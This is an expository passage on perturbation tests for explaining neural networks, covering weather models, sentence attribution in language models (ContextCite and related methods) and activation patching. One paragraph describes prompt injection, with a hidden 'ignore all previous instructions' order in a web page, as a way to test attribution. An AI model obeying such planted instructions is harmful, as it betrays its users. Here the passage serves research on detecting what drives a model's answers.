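The meaning of the score also depends on how the shock enters the data. Paranhos rescales every series to run from −1 to 1. If the shock added the same amount to every month before rescaling, the rescaling would remove it, and the score would measure only the randomness of training. If the shock affected only some months, the input would contain an unusual event, since a normally distributed series moves by three standard deviations about once in 370 months, or 31 years. A shock of that size to consumption alone, with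 income unchanged, would be rarer still.

Even a clean version of this test would measure how far forecasts move, not whether a series makes them more accurate. If the labour-market series are redundant, their average effect could also be low even though the network depends on them as a group. Shocking the whole group at once would test this.

Paranhos compared an LSTM network that received consumer-price data with one that didn't. Their typical errors in forecasting inflation two years ahead were 0.91 and 0.92 times that of a simple benchmark. The other input series evidently contain most of the same information about future inflation, but the network that received consumer prices may still have used them.

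### Local disturbances in Pangu-Weather

Neural weather models forecast the atmosphere without solving the equations of fluid motion. Pangu-Weather, one of the first to match the best conventional models, learned from the 1979 to 2017 portion of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. It takes in 69 global maps of wind, temperature, humidity and pressure at different heights, about 70 million numbers, and outputs the same maps for a later time. Separate networks forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead.

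Removing one of the 70 million numbers in Pangu-Weather's input would show very little, because neighbouring values are almost the same. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) instead added disturbances that were large enough to matter but limited to one region. In the real atmosphere, a disturbance takes time to affect distant places. Pangu-Weather's training did not impose this delay, and they expected the disturbances to cause an immediate global response.

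To isolate a disturbance, they needed a background that stays still. They started from the average atmosphere for a season, $\bar x$, but the network $N$ changes even this average state from one step to the next. They therefore subtracted that change at every step:

$$x(t+1) = N(x(t)) - \big[N(\bar x) - \bar x\big] + f$$

Here $f$ is an optional push, such as constant heating. If $x$ starts at the average $\bar x$ and $f$ is zero, $x$ stays there. Any later difference from the average must therefore come from the disturbance.

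| Disturbance | Expected response | Observed response |
|---|---|---|
| Weak heating near the equator, 0.1 °C a day | A known wind pattern near the heating, and waves that spread out of the tropics | Both appeared, and the waves grew over 20 days |
| A trough of low pressure over the western North Pacific in winter | A surface storm to its east, then a chain of further weather systems | Both appeared within four days |
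| A change in the height of one pressure level, with no matching wind | Air flows towards the low, then turns until it circles it | The wind turned almost fully in about six hours |
| Low-pressure systems of different strengths in the subtropical Atlantic | Strong ones become hurricanes if the air is moist | Those above about 5 hPa intensified, but not in dry air |

All four responses spread outward from the disturbance, contrary to what Hakim and Masanam had expected. This makes the result more convincing than one from a test designed to confirm that the model works. Some variations also matched known weather. When Hakim and Masanam repeated the Pacific experiment in summer conditions, the storms were much weaker. When they moved the pressure disturbance to the equator, where the Earth's rotation has less effect on the wind, the wind turned more slowly.

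The third experiment is the furthest from the training data. In the storm and hurricane experiments, Hakim and Masanam changed all the variables together, using patterns that usually accompany low pressure at the chosen place. This resembles conditional replacement, because the wind and temperature fit the pressure. In the third experiment they changed only one variable and left the wind alone, as in marginal replacement. The atmosphere outside the tropics seldom looks like this, yet the network's response was close to what physics predicts. After one hour the wind reached about 5 metres per second and blew towards the low. After six hours it ran almost parallel to the lines of equal height, and the low had weakened from 100 metres to 58.

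Off-distribution inputs don't always produce meaningless outputs. Pangu-Weather extrapolated reasonably here, but a tester could only know this by comparing its output with an independent prediction from physics. There is no such prediction for a shuffled series of exchange rates or a photograph with grey patches.

Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments themselves and compared the results qualitatively with published theory and observations. They didn't run a physics model from the same starting states, so we don't know whether the waves had the right strength. The humidity test is also limited because it used completely dry air, which is unrealistic. The hurricane's decay in dry air fits the physics, since storms get their energy from condensing water, but reducing the humidity gradually would give better evidence that the network has learned this relationship.

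### Very small initial errors

Physics models also predict how forecasts should respond to errors in the starting state that are too small to notice. These errors grow quickly in storm clouds, spread to larger scales, and make the weather unpredictable after about two weeks, which meteorologists call the butterfly effect. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) tested whether Pangu-Weather reproduces it.

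They ran Pangu-Weather and a physics model called ICON from several slightly different versions of the weather on 26 June 2021. In one set of runs, the differences were as large as the current uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. In the other, they were a thousand times smaller. Selz and Craig measured how far the runs spread apart by the variance of the wind at an altitude of about nine kilometres:

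$$DKE = \text{var}(u) + \text{var}(v)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the eastward and northward wind speeds.

With the full-size differences, the two models' results mostly agreed. After three days, Pangu-Weather's spread was about half of ICON's, and the two models' maps of where the runs diverged had a correlation of 0.56. Apart from a drop on the first day, the spread grew at similar rates in both models.

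With the tiny differences, ICON's spread grew explosively at first and then more slowly. Pangu-Weather's spread grew only 3.1-fold in three days, compared with 2.3-fold for full-size differences, and was by then about 100,000 times smaller than ICON's. The correlation between the two models' maps fell to about 0.05. Pangu-Weather behaved almost like a linear function, in which a change a thousand times smaller produces a response a thousand times smaller. If the atmosphere behaved this way, better measurements could extend weather forecasts without limit.

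The models' ordinary accuracy would not have revealed this. Both models' wind forecasts for three days ahead had a typical error of between 4.6 and 4.9 metres per second, with Pangu-Weather slightly more accurate. Like the bank's income-only and tax-only networks, the models give similar outputs on realistic cases but differ on kinds of input not found in the data.

Selz and Craig think the failure comes from the training data. Even the best reconstructions of past weather contain errors much larger than the tiny differences in the experiment, so the training data contain no examples of how such differences grow. Nobody has observed the butterfly effect directly, because that would require a second Earth that differed only slightly from ours. The expected response therefore comes from physics models and theory, and the size of the effect depends on the model. ICON's spread after three days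 was about four times larger on a 2.5-kilometre grid than on a 20-kilometre one.

### Fast growth that was only noise

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig repeated the experiment with Pangu-Weather and five newer models: Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM. On graphics processors, Pangu-Weather again showed no fast growth, and neither did Aurora. The other four showed some fast growth, and GraphCast came closest to ICON.

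The size of the response alone was not enough to show that these four models had learned the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig also checked where the growth happened. In ICON it occurred mainly where rain was falling, because storm clouds amplify the differences. In the four neural models it was spread evenly over the map and had no close connection with rain. When Selz and Craig ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors instead, the fast growth disappeared. GraphCast's spread became about five times smaller. They concluded that the growth came from numerical noise in the computation.

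This problem can affect any test with very small perturbations, including estimating a gradient from two nearly identical inputs. If the change in output is no larger than the noise, it can't show how the model uses the input. Running the test on a second type of processor is a useful check, but an unchanged result wouldn't rule out noise, since GraphCast's noise persisted on both types.

The 2026 results also make Selz and Craig's explanation more plausible. The models differ greatly in size and design, but all learned from similar reconstructions of past weather, and none reproduced the effect correctly. A coarse grid is unlikely to be the main reason they failed, because ICON showed fast growth even on an 80-kilometre grid, where its winds were about as smooth as those of most neural models.

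### Random noise, selected disturbances and gradients

The form of a disturbance can matter as much as its size. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) compares two changes to Pangu-Weather's starting state: random noise and singular vectors, which are patterns calculated to grow quickly. The network strongly damped the random noise in its first step but responded very differently to the singular vectors. The paper suggests that Pangu-Weather filters out unpredictable detail by compressing its input into a much smaller internal representation.

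A test that used only random noise would therefore make the network look insensitive to its starting state. That result would be right for random measurement errors, but it would mislead someone asking which changes in today's weather would alter the forecast most.

The gradient answers the second question for small changes, and one backward pass computes it for all 70 million inputs. The resulting sensitivity map shows where slightly raising the temperature or wind would strengthen or weaken a chosen storm. Physics models can produce the same kind of map with an adjoint, a version of the model that traces effects backwards in time. This allows a direct comparison between the two kinds of model, as the blog post *sensitivity fields* (2025) explains.

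Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, applied this approach to the second version of FourCastNet, using cyclone Xynthia, which struck western Europe in 2010. The perturbation is an infinitesimal change to each starting value, and the expected response is the physics model's map of how sensitive the forecast is to those changes. This comparison is more demanding than checking a forecast, because two models can predict the same storm but differ in which starting changes would have made it stronger. It also avoids a weakness in Hakim and Masanam's tests, since both models start from the same weather. But the maps cover only small changes around one event, and the physics model's map contains that model's errors.

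*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2026) sets out another approach, which transfers disturbances from one model to another. It finds disturbances that grow rapidly in FuXi, a neural model, then adds them to the starting state of WRF, a physics model. The disturbances should grow similarly in WRF if FuXi's sensitivity reflects the atmosphere, but less strongly if it comes from a quirk of FuXi. This test is useful because a search for the disturbance with the largest effect is especially likely to find quirks.

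### Realistic behaviour and physical principles

Hakim and Masanam conclude from their experiments that Pangu-Weather "encodes realistic physics". This is a fair description if it means that the network responds to a disturbance much as the atmosphere does. Saying that the network computes its forecasts from something like the laws of motion would be a stronger claim.

A table of how long a ball takes to fall from each whole number of metres from 1 to 10 illustrates the difference. Averaging the entries for 7 and 8 metres gives the time from 7.5 metres to within a thousandth of a second. The estimates therefore change correctly with height, though the table contains no law of gravity. They become inaccurate outside the table's range. Extending the line between the last two entries to 40 metres gives 3.6 seconds, while the correct time is 2.9.

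Tests outside the range of the training data therefore separate the two claims better. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from a weather model's training data, then tested it on category 5 storms. The model could not forecast them accurately. It failed like the table, even though the weaker storms it had trained on obey the same physics as stronger ones. But the model showed promise in forecasting strong storms in one region after learning from strong storms in another, so it had learned more than a list of storms and places.

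This also limits what the hurricane experiment can show about Pangu-Weather. The model's training data contained 39 years of tropical storms, including many that formed from weak low-pressure systems over the Atlantic. A network could have passed the test by interpolating well between those cases.

Results can also look realistic but contain physical errors. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a study of the winds inside storms generated by two neural models. Many of the storms looked convincing, but their winds, particularly near the centre, departed noticeably from gradient wind balance, a basic relationship between wind and pressure in mature cyclones. Hakim and Masanam judged their storms mainly by shape, track and strength, so they could have missed errors of this kind.

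A model can also fail one of these tests even though it uses physical laws. NeuralGCM calculates the large-scale movement of air by solving known physical equations with a conventional solver, and uses a neural network only for smaller processes such as cloud formation. Yet on an ordinary processor it wrongly showed no fast growth of tiny errors. Pangu-Weather, which doesn't use any such equations, had the same fault.

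Some researchers now look inside the networks instead of altering their inputs. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) studies GraphCast with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into many individual features. It compares features in the eighth layer with the position, intensity and pressure structure of cyclones. A close match would show that the layer contains information about the storm. Testing whether the forecast depends on that information would require changing the feature and rerunning the rest of the network. That is also a perturbation test, and the altered feature can be off-distribution, just as an altered input can.

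## Removing parts of a language model's prompt

A chatbot that answers a question about the news usually works from articles that its software has found and placed in the prompt, the text a language model receives as input. A user may want to know which sentence in the articles led to the answer. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. A tester can therefore delete a sentence and measure how much less probable the original answer becomes.

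The answer itself stays fixed. The tester feeds the model the shortened prompt followed by the same answer, and multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

$$f(v) = p(R \mid C_v, Q) = \prod_i p(r_i \mid C_v, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

$R$ is the answer, with tokens $r_1, r_2, \ldots$, and $Q$ is the question. The list $v$ has a 1 for each sentence kept and a 0 for each sentence removed, and $C_v$ is the context (here, the articles) after those removals. If removing a sentence lowers the answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, its log-probability falls by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

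The tester could instead let the model write a new answer after each removal and compare it with the original. But random sampling can change the answer even when the prompt stays the same. Scoring a fixed answer avoids this randomness and takes only one run per removal.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the sentences that cause an answer from those that support it. Suppose an article says that a company's profits fell to 5 million euros, and the model misreads this and writes that they fell by 5 million. A search for supporting sentences may find nothing, but a removal test should find the sentence that the model misread. Many chatbots write their own citations, and these can point to a sentence that supports the answer but had no effect on it. Such a citation is plausible but not faithful.

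### From random removals to a linear fit

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, scores the sentences of a context as follows:

1. Split the context into $d$ sentences.
2. Choose $n$ random subsets of the sentences, so that each sentence has an even chance of staying in.
3. For each subset, compute the probability $p$ of the original answer and convert it to a logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
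4. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the list of sentences kept.
5. Use the model's weights as the sentences' scores.

The conversion in step 3 helps because a linear model can predict values above 1 or below 0, which are impossible for probabilities but not for logits. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 have logits of 0, about 2.2 and about 4.6.

The fit in step 4 uses a technique called LASSO, which penalizes large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero:

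$$\min_{w,\,b} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(g(v_i) - w \cdot v_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|$$

Here $g(v_i)$ is the logit for the $i$-th subset, $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite used only 32 random removals. Ordinary regression could not determine 98 weights and a constant from 32 measurements. LASSO can if most of the true weights are close to zero, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that they often are. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the answer's probability by at least a factor of two, and few sentences met that standard even in long contexts. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and removing both changed the logit by about the sum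 of their separate effects.

The method closely resembles LIME, but it gives all subsets equal weight. If it used every subset and no penalty, its scores would be the Banzhaf values of the logit. A sentence's score therefore describes its average effect when about half the other sentences are missing, which may differ from its effect in the prompt the user sent.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores in two ways. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. They also removed random sets of sentences, added up the scores of the remaining sentences, and calculated the rank correlation between these sums and the answer's actual probabilities, which they call the linear datamodeling score. They tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on answering questions about a Wikipedia article, answering questions that need several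 documents, and summarising news articles, with up to 1,000 examples of each task.

With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a measure of each sentence's similarity to the answer. Attention did almost as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. When the test removes only one sentence, ContextCite can at best match leave-one-out, but it needs fewer runs. The correlation test favours ContextCite because it uses the same kind of random removals that ContextCite learned from. The specific removals are new, however, so the test is still useful evidence that the scores generalise beyond the removals used to fit them.

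Removal scores can also be tested by planting an instruction in the prompt. If the model does something that only the planted instruction asks for, the tester knows what caused it without comparing one removal score with another. Prompt injection attacks work this way: someone hides an instruction in a web page or document, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, and the model follows it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted both handwritten attacks and attacks found by automatic optimisation, and ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time.

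Llama-3-8B also answered questions again using only the highest-scoring sentences, and its answers improved on two datasets. This makes the scores useful, but it is weaker evidence that they show what the model relied on, because any method that finds relevant sentences could improve the answers.

### Two sentences that state the same fact

News articles often repeat one another, so redundancy is common in prompts. Suppose a context contains "The committee met in Oslo" and "Oslo hosted the committee", and the question is where the committee met. The model gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.9 (a logit of 2.2) if the context contains at least one of these sentences and 0.1 (a logit of −2.2) if it contains neither.

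Leave-one-out gives both redundant sentences a score of zero. ContextCite does better because a quarter of its random removals leave out both. If all four combinations of keeping or removing the two sentences appear equally often, a fit without a penalty gives each sentence a weight of 2.2.

Suppose the context instead contains "The committee met in Dr Lund's home town" and "Dr Lund's home town is Oslo". The model needs both sentences, so the probability is 0.9 with both and 0.1 otherwise. ContextCite again gives each sentence a score of 2.2, so its scores are the same whether one sentence is enough or both are necessary. Only the constant $b$ differs, and it isn't part of the scores.

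Madsen and colleagues use the term agreement for the first condition in their definition of faithfulness, and it helps to state what has gone wrong. If $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in the output's logit and $\hat\Delta\ell$ is the change that the scores predict, then

$$|\Delta\ell - \hat\Delta\ell| \le \xi$$

must hold for every change in a stated family, where $\xi$ is the tolerance. The table applies this to the Oslo examples. It measures leave-one-out in logits and predicts the effect of removing both sentences by adding their scores.

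| Case | Sentences removed | Actual fall in logit | Leave-one-out's prediction | ContextCite's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | one | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Either is enough | both | 4.4 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Both are necessary | one | 4.4 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Both are necessary | both | 4.4 | 8.8 | 4.4 |

Leave-one-out correctly predicts the effect of removing either part alone, while ContextCite correctly predicts the effect of removing both. Neither method is faithful for both kinds of removal unless the tolerance is very loose, so a report of such scores should state which removals they are meant to predict. The rank correlation that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use would not reveal the errors in the first case, because it is still about 0.82 over the four combinations. Running both methods on the same prompt would reveal them, because the methods disagree in a different direction in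 each case.

A model's reliance on a fact is harder to detect when the prompt repeats that fact. If five articles repeat it, only one random removal in 32 leaves out all five sentences, and there is a 36% chance that none of ContextCite's 32 removals leaves them all out. All five would then score close to zero, although the answer came from them. More removals would help, and so would grouping sentences that say the same thing and removing them together.

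### Answers from memory

Language models also learn facts during training. A model asked for the capital of France will probably name Paris whether or not its prompt contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France". *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), an opinion paper about language models' explanations of their own answers, gives this as a reason not to judge explanations by perturbation tests. It points out that models may still label a review as positive or negative after a tester has removed every word that expresses a feeling, and that models answer questions when the prompt lacks the necessary information.

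In the Paris example, though, a score of zero is the right answer for someone who wants to know whether the sentence made a difference. Cohen-Wang and colleagues want this result when a model draws on its training, because the user can then see that the statement doesn't depend on the articles. Herrewijnen and colleagues also acknowledge that an unchanged output can be evidence. If a model cites the word "dreadful" to explain its verdict on a film review, but gives the same verdict without that word, its explanation is probably wrong.

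Redundancy makes the conclusion probable rather than certain. The model may read the sentence about Paris when it is there and use its memory when it is not. Its memory then acts as a second copy of the sentence, which the tester can't remove by editing the prompt. A score of zero shows that the sentence was unnecessary, but not that the model ignored it.

Changing the fact separates these possibilities better than removing it. If the prompt gives France's capital as Lyon and the model answers "Lyon", it must be using the prompt. If it still answers "Paris", it is relying on what it learned in training instead, at least when the prompt's claim is this implausible. Facts about invented people or companies avoid the problem because the model can't have learned them in training, but tests with them don't show how it handles familiar facts.

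### Refusals, odd text and punctuation

Removing text can also change how the model treats the request. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that an altered prompt may trigger a refusal, especially if the text has become unnatural. Suppose a user asks how a burglar might enter a museum and adds that the question is for a novel. Without the sentence about the novel, the model may refuse, and the probability of the original answer then falls sharply. The sentence correctly gets a high score because the answer depended on it, even though it contains nothing about museums or locks.

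If the tester instead deletes scattered words and the model replies that it can't understand the question, the probability of the original answer also falls, but because the prompt has become gibberish. The score alone doesn't show whether the removal took out a fact, took out a justification or damaged a sentence. The tester can often find out by letting the model write a new answer after the removal and reading it. Removing whole sentences also helps, since the remaining text is usually grammatical.

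Herrewijnen and colleagues raise a similar concern about tests in which another language model rewrites the prompt. The rewritten text may contain patterns that a model responds to, such as a style like its own, so a rewrite can remove one influence and add another.

Even changes that don't alter a prompt's meaning can have large effects. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) compared prompts that differed only in formatting, such as separators, spacing and capital letters. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. This was the largest difference found, and the model dates from 2023, so the figure doesn't show the typical effect of formatting in current models. But Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research from as late as 2025 that finds models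 sensitive to wording and punctuation.

Deleting a sentence also deletes its full stop, moves everything after it and may leave an oddly shaped paragraph. These changes may cause part of the measured effect. They do affect the network, but a reader who sees a high score will assume that the model used the sentence's content. A tester can estimate the formatting effect by changing line breaks or replacing the sentence with an irrelevant one of the same length. If such edits move the answer's log-probability by 0.5, a drop of 0.4 after deleting a sentence is no evidence that its content mattered.

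Averaging over many removals reduces this problem. Suppose formatting adds independent noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to the logit of each run. Leave-one-out takes the difference between two runs, which has noise of $1.41\sigma$. Averaging 16 runs with a sentence and 16 without it, then taking the difference, reduces the noise to $0.35\sigma$. ContextCite makes roughly this comparison, though it also has to separate the sentence's effect from those of other sentences removed at the same time. Averaging doesn't remove an effect that occurs every time the sentence is missing, such as a broken list.

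These difficulties justify adding controls more than abandoning the tests. Herrewijnen and colleagues want explanations that help people act, and they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. Researchers therefore need to measure faithfulness, and changing the input is one of the few ways to do so without access to the network's internal states.

### Keeping the same amount of text

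Soft-NC and Soft-NS are versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that avoid removing all the top-ranked words at once. They remove words at random by setting each removed word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, to zero. If a word has an attribution score of 0.8, Soft-NS keeps it with a probability of 0.8, while Soft-NC removes it with that probability. Both tests then measure how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved, relative to an input with every embedding set to zero.

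*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that these scores unfairly favor attribution methods that assign generally high values, because those methods keep more of the text and so change the output less. On film reviews with a Llama model, random attributions kept 80 words on average, while three gradient-based methods (DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient) kept between 18 and 21. The random attributions scored better than these established methods, with a Soft-NS of 0.132 compared with 0.087 to 0.089.

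They correct this by raising all the attribution scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one method gives four words the scores (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and another gives (0.64, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16). Both rank the same word first, but the first method keeps two words on average and the second only 1.12. With a target of 0.5, the first method's scores stay the same. The second method's scores require $\alpha = 0.5$, which makes them identical to the first method's, so the two methods now get the same grade.

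Huang and Chan compared eight attribution methods with random scores on a Llama and a Mistral model, using three classification datasets and two that require longer answers. They varied the target $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and averaged 15 random draws at each value. On the corrected Soft-NS, every method beat random scores on average, but on the corrected Soft-NC, random scores still beat at least two methods on each model. Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above 0.5. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the model needs a lot of surrounding text or because the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

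Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, had the highest average on the corrected Soft-NC for both models. For one of the models, that lead depends on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. All the methods scored above 1.5 on that dataset, meaning that removing some words moved the output further than blanking the whole input did. On the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.55, while attention and a method called Value Zeroing each averaged 0.57.

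The correction makes comparisons between methods fairer, but the inputs are still artificial. No ordinary text produces an embedding of zeros, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs may differ from natural text.

### Answers that depend on earlier steps

Language models often write out intermediate steps before a final answer. Suppose a prompt says that a box holds 12 eggs, that Anna buys three boxes and that she breaks four eggs. The model writes "12 × 3 = 36" and then "36 − 4 = 32". If a tester keeps the first line in place and scores only the second, deleting the 12 from the prompt may have almost no effect, because the model can read 36 from the first line.

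Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace influence through such steps. Their method, CAGE, scores the effect of every earlier sentence on each generated sentence, whether the earlier sentence came from the prompt or from the model. It replaces negative scores with zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. It then multiplies the influences along each path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the paths. If the matrix $A$ holds the direct influences, the total influences are

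$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

In the egg example, suppose the first line depends 0.5 on the size of a box and 0.5 on the number of boxes. The last line depends 0.6 on the first line, 0.3 on the broken eggs, and 0.05 on each of the other two facts.

| Prompt sentence | Direct influence on the last line | Total influence |
|---|---|---|
| A box holds 12 eggs | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
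| Anna buys three boxes | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| She breaks four eggs | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The direct influences are the right measure of which parts of the prompt the model used while writing the last line, but the total influences are better for finding where the answer came from.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. They measured the fraction of real sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. When they computed influences by removing sentences, CAGE raised this fraction from 0.19–0.26 to 0.42–0.44 on four Llama and Qwen models. CAGE did better than the direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons, which also covered gradients and other base methods. But the measure assumes that the model uses every real sentence about equally, which nobody has established,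 and the inserted sentences are unusually easy to ignore.

In deletion tests on three datasets, CAGE also beat the direct scores in all 80 comparisons in the main results, with average improvements of 11% and 16% in two sets of tests. The tests replaced sentences with an end-of-text token, which doesn't normally appear in the middle of a prompt. Some of the base methods used the same replacement, so they may share its biases. Any such bias would apply to both CAGE and the direct scores, so it can't easily explain why CAGE did better.

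Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as a simplified model of influence, not a description of the network's computation. Setting negative scores to zero hides sentences that made the answer less likely. Scaling the influences to add up to 1 hides cases where the model answers from memory. If a model would name Paris whatever the prompt contained, tiny effects from irrelevant sentences would still be scaled up until the prompt appeared to account for the whole answer. Reporting the original effect sizes next to the graph would prevent this misreading.

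A tester can also measure total influence directly by removing a sentence and letting the model write all its steps again. This requires generating many answers, because random sampling now affects the results, but it doesn't assume that influence multiplies along paths.

### A second model that predicts the scores

Companies that sell access to a model often return only its text, without the probabilities that ContextCite needs. For such cases, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train a surrogate model on prompts and answers collected from the model they want to explain. The surrogate learns to distinguish prompt and answer sentences that belong together from mismatched pairs. A small network then learns to select only the prompt sentences that fit a chosen answer sentence.

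Training takes about 20,000 queries to the original model, but explaining an answer afterwards takes none. Rezaee and colleagues compare this with a version of LIME that uses 1,000 queries per prompt, so their method needs fewer queries in total after 20 prompts. Compared with ContextCite, which uses 32 removals per prompt on models that reveal probabilities, it would break even at 625 prompts.

In a test of faithfulness, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B wrote short biographies from lists of facts. Each model then wrote one biography from only the selected facts and another from only the other facts, and a third model judged whether each new biography still implied the original sentence. If the selection is faithful, the gap between the two results should be large.

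| Method | Gap, Llama | Gap, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| The model's own choice of facts | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.283 |

Rezaee and colleagues say that the surrogate beats the models' own explanations, but it did not beat Gemma's. LIME beat the surrogate on both models, both on this measure and on two others, one based on similarity of meaning and one on the probability of the original sentence. On the probability measure, matching words between the facts and the biography gave a gap of 0.725 on both models, compared with 0.124 and 0.204 for the surrogate. This task is easy for word matching because biographies tend to copy the facts word for word.

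A method can also widen the gap by selecting more facts. Selecting the whole list would leave the biography intact in one condition and remove everything in the other, which would produce a large gap without showing which facts the model relied on. Huang and Chan found the same problem in the soft scores, and requiring every method to select the same number of facts would solve it here too.

A more basic limitation is that the surrogate mainly learns which sentences go together. If a prompt states a fact the model already knew, the surrogate may select that sentence because it helps predict the answer, even though removing it would change nothing. Rezaee and colleagues accept that their method is observational. They also include an optional step in which the surrogate learns from the original model's answers to shortened prompts, which would give it some evidence about the effects of removing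 sentences.

### Training a model so that removal is valid

Madsen and colleagues' second condition, validity, is that training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs. If the model had never learned to handle missing text, scores that perfectly predicted the effects of removing text would satisfy agreement but not validity.

Madsen and colleagues trained their model, Steerling-8B, on text with gaps. A mask token replaces each token with probability $t$, which varies between 0 and 1, and the model learns to restore the originals. The mask token therefore comes to mean that there is no information at that position. To score an input token, the tester replaces it with the mask token and measures the change in the output's logit. Earlier work had added masks when adjusting an existing model, but Steerling-8B was trained with them from the start, on 1.2 trillion tokens of text followed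 by another 150 billion.

Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Its score also reflects other parts of the design, such as a layer that represents ideas a person can name, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking.

Masked training makes the removal of a single token familiar to a model, but may not do the same for the removal of a whole sentence. If training masks each token independently with probability one half, a particular 20-token sentence disappears completely about once in a million passes, and about half of the surrounding text is then usually missing too. A prompt with only one sentence masked would still be rare. Training on text with whole sentences missing would make ContextCite's removals more valid.

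Valid removals don't solve the other problems. In the Oslo example, a model trained on masked inputs could still get the answer from either sentence, so leave-one-out would still give both a score of zero. Masking part of the prompt also doesn't remove what the model memorized in training.

### Copying internal states between runs

Removing text shows which parts of a prompt affect an answer, but not where in the network their information travels. Activation patching tests this by copying internal states from one run to another. Suppose the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" makes the model predict "Paris". The tester records the network's internal states during this clean run. The tester then does a corrupted run with an altered prompt, such as one about the Colosseum, for which the model predicts "Rome". Finally, the tester repeats the corrupted run but replaces one component's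 state with its state from the clean run.

If $D$ is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the share of the original preference that the component restores is

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the value is 4 for the clean run, −3 for the corrupted run and 1.5 for the patched run, patching restores 4.5/7, or 64%, of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. Patching requires access to the network's internal states, whereas ContextCite needs only the probabilities of the answer. But the two methods are closely related, because patching also starts from an altered prompt and its result depends on the alteration.

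*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared corrupting a prompt by swapping a word for a similar one, as in the Colosseum example, with corrupting it by adding random noise to the word's embedding. It found that the choice of method can change which parts of the network appear important.

A small invented network shows why. One component recognises a famous building and adds 3 to the logits of both "Paris" and "Rome". Another identifies which building it is and adds 2 to the logit of the right city. A city with logit $\ell$ has a weight of $e^{\ell}$, and all other tokens together have a weight of 10. In the clean run, "Paris" has a probability of 0.83. The table gives its probability in the corrupted runs, assuming that noise disables both components.

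| Corruption | Without patching | First component restored | Second component restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum instead of Eiffel Tower | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Noise | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

After the swap, restoring the first component has no effect, because the Colosseum is also a famous building. After the noise, restoring it has as much effect as restoring the second. Both results are correct, because the swap identifies the components that make the model output "Paris" instead of "Rome", while the noise identifies those it needs to output "Paris" at all. The two tests can therefore give different lists of important components without contradicting each other.

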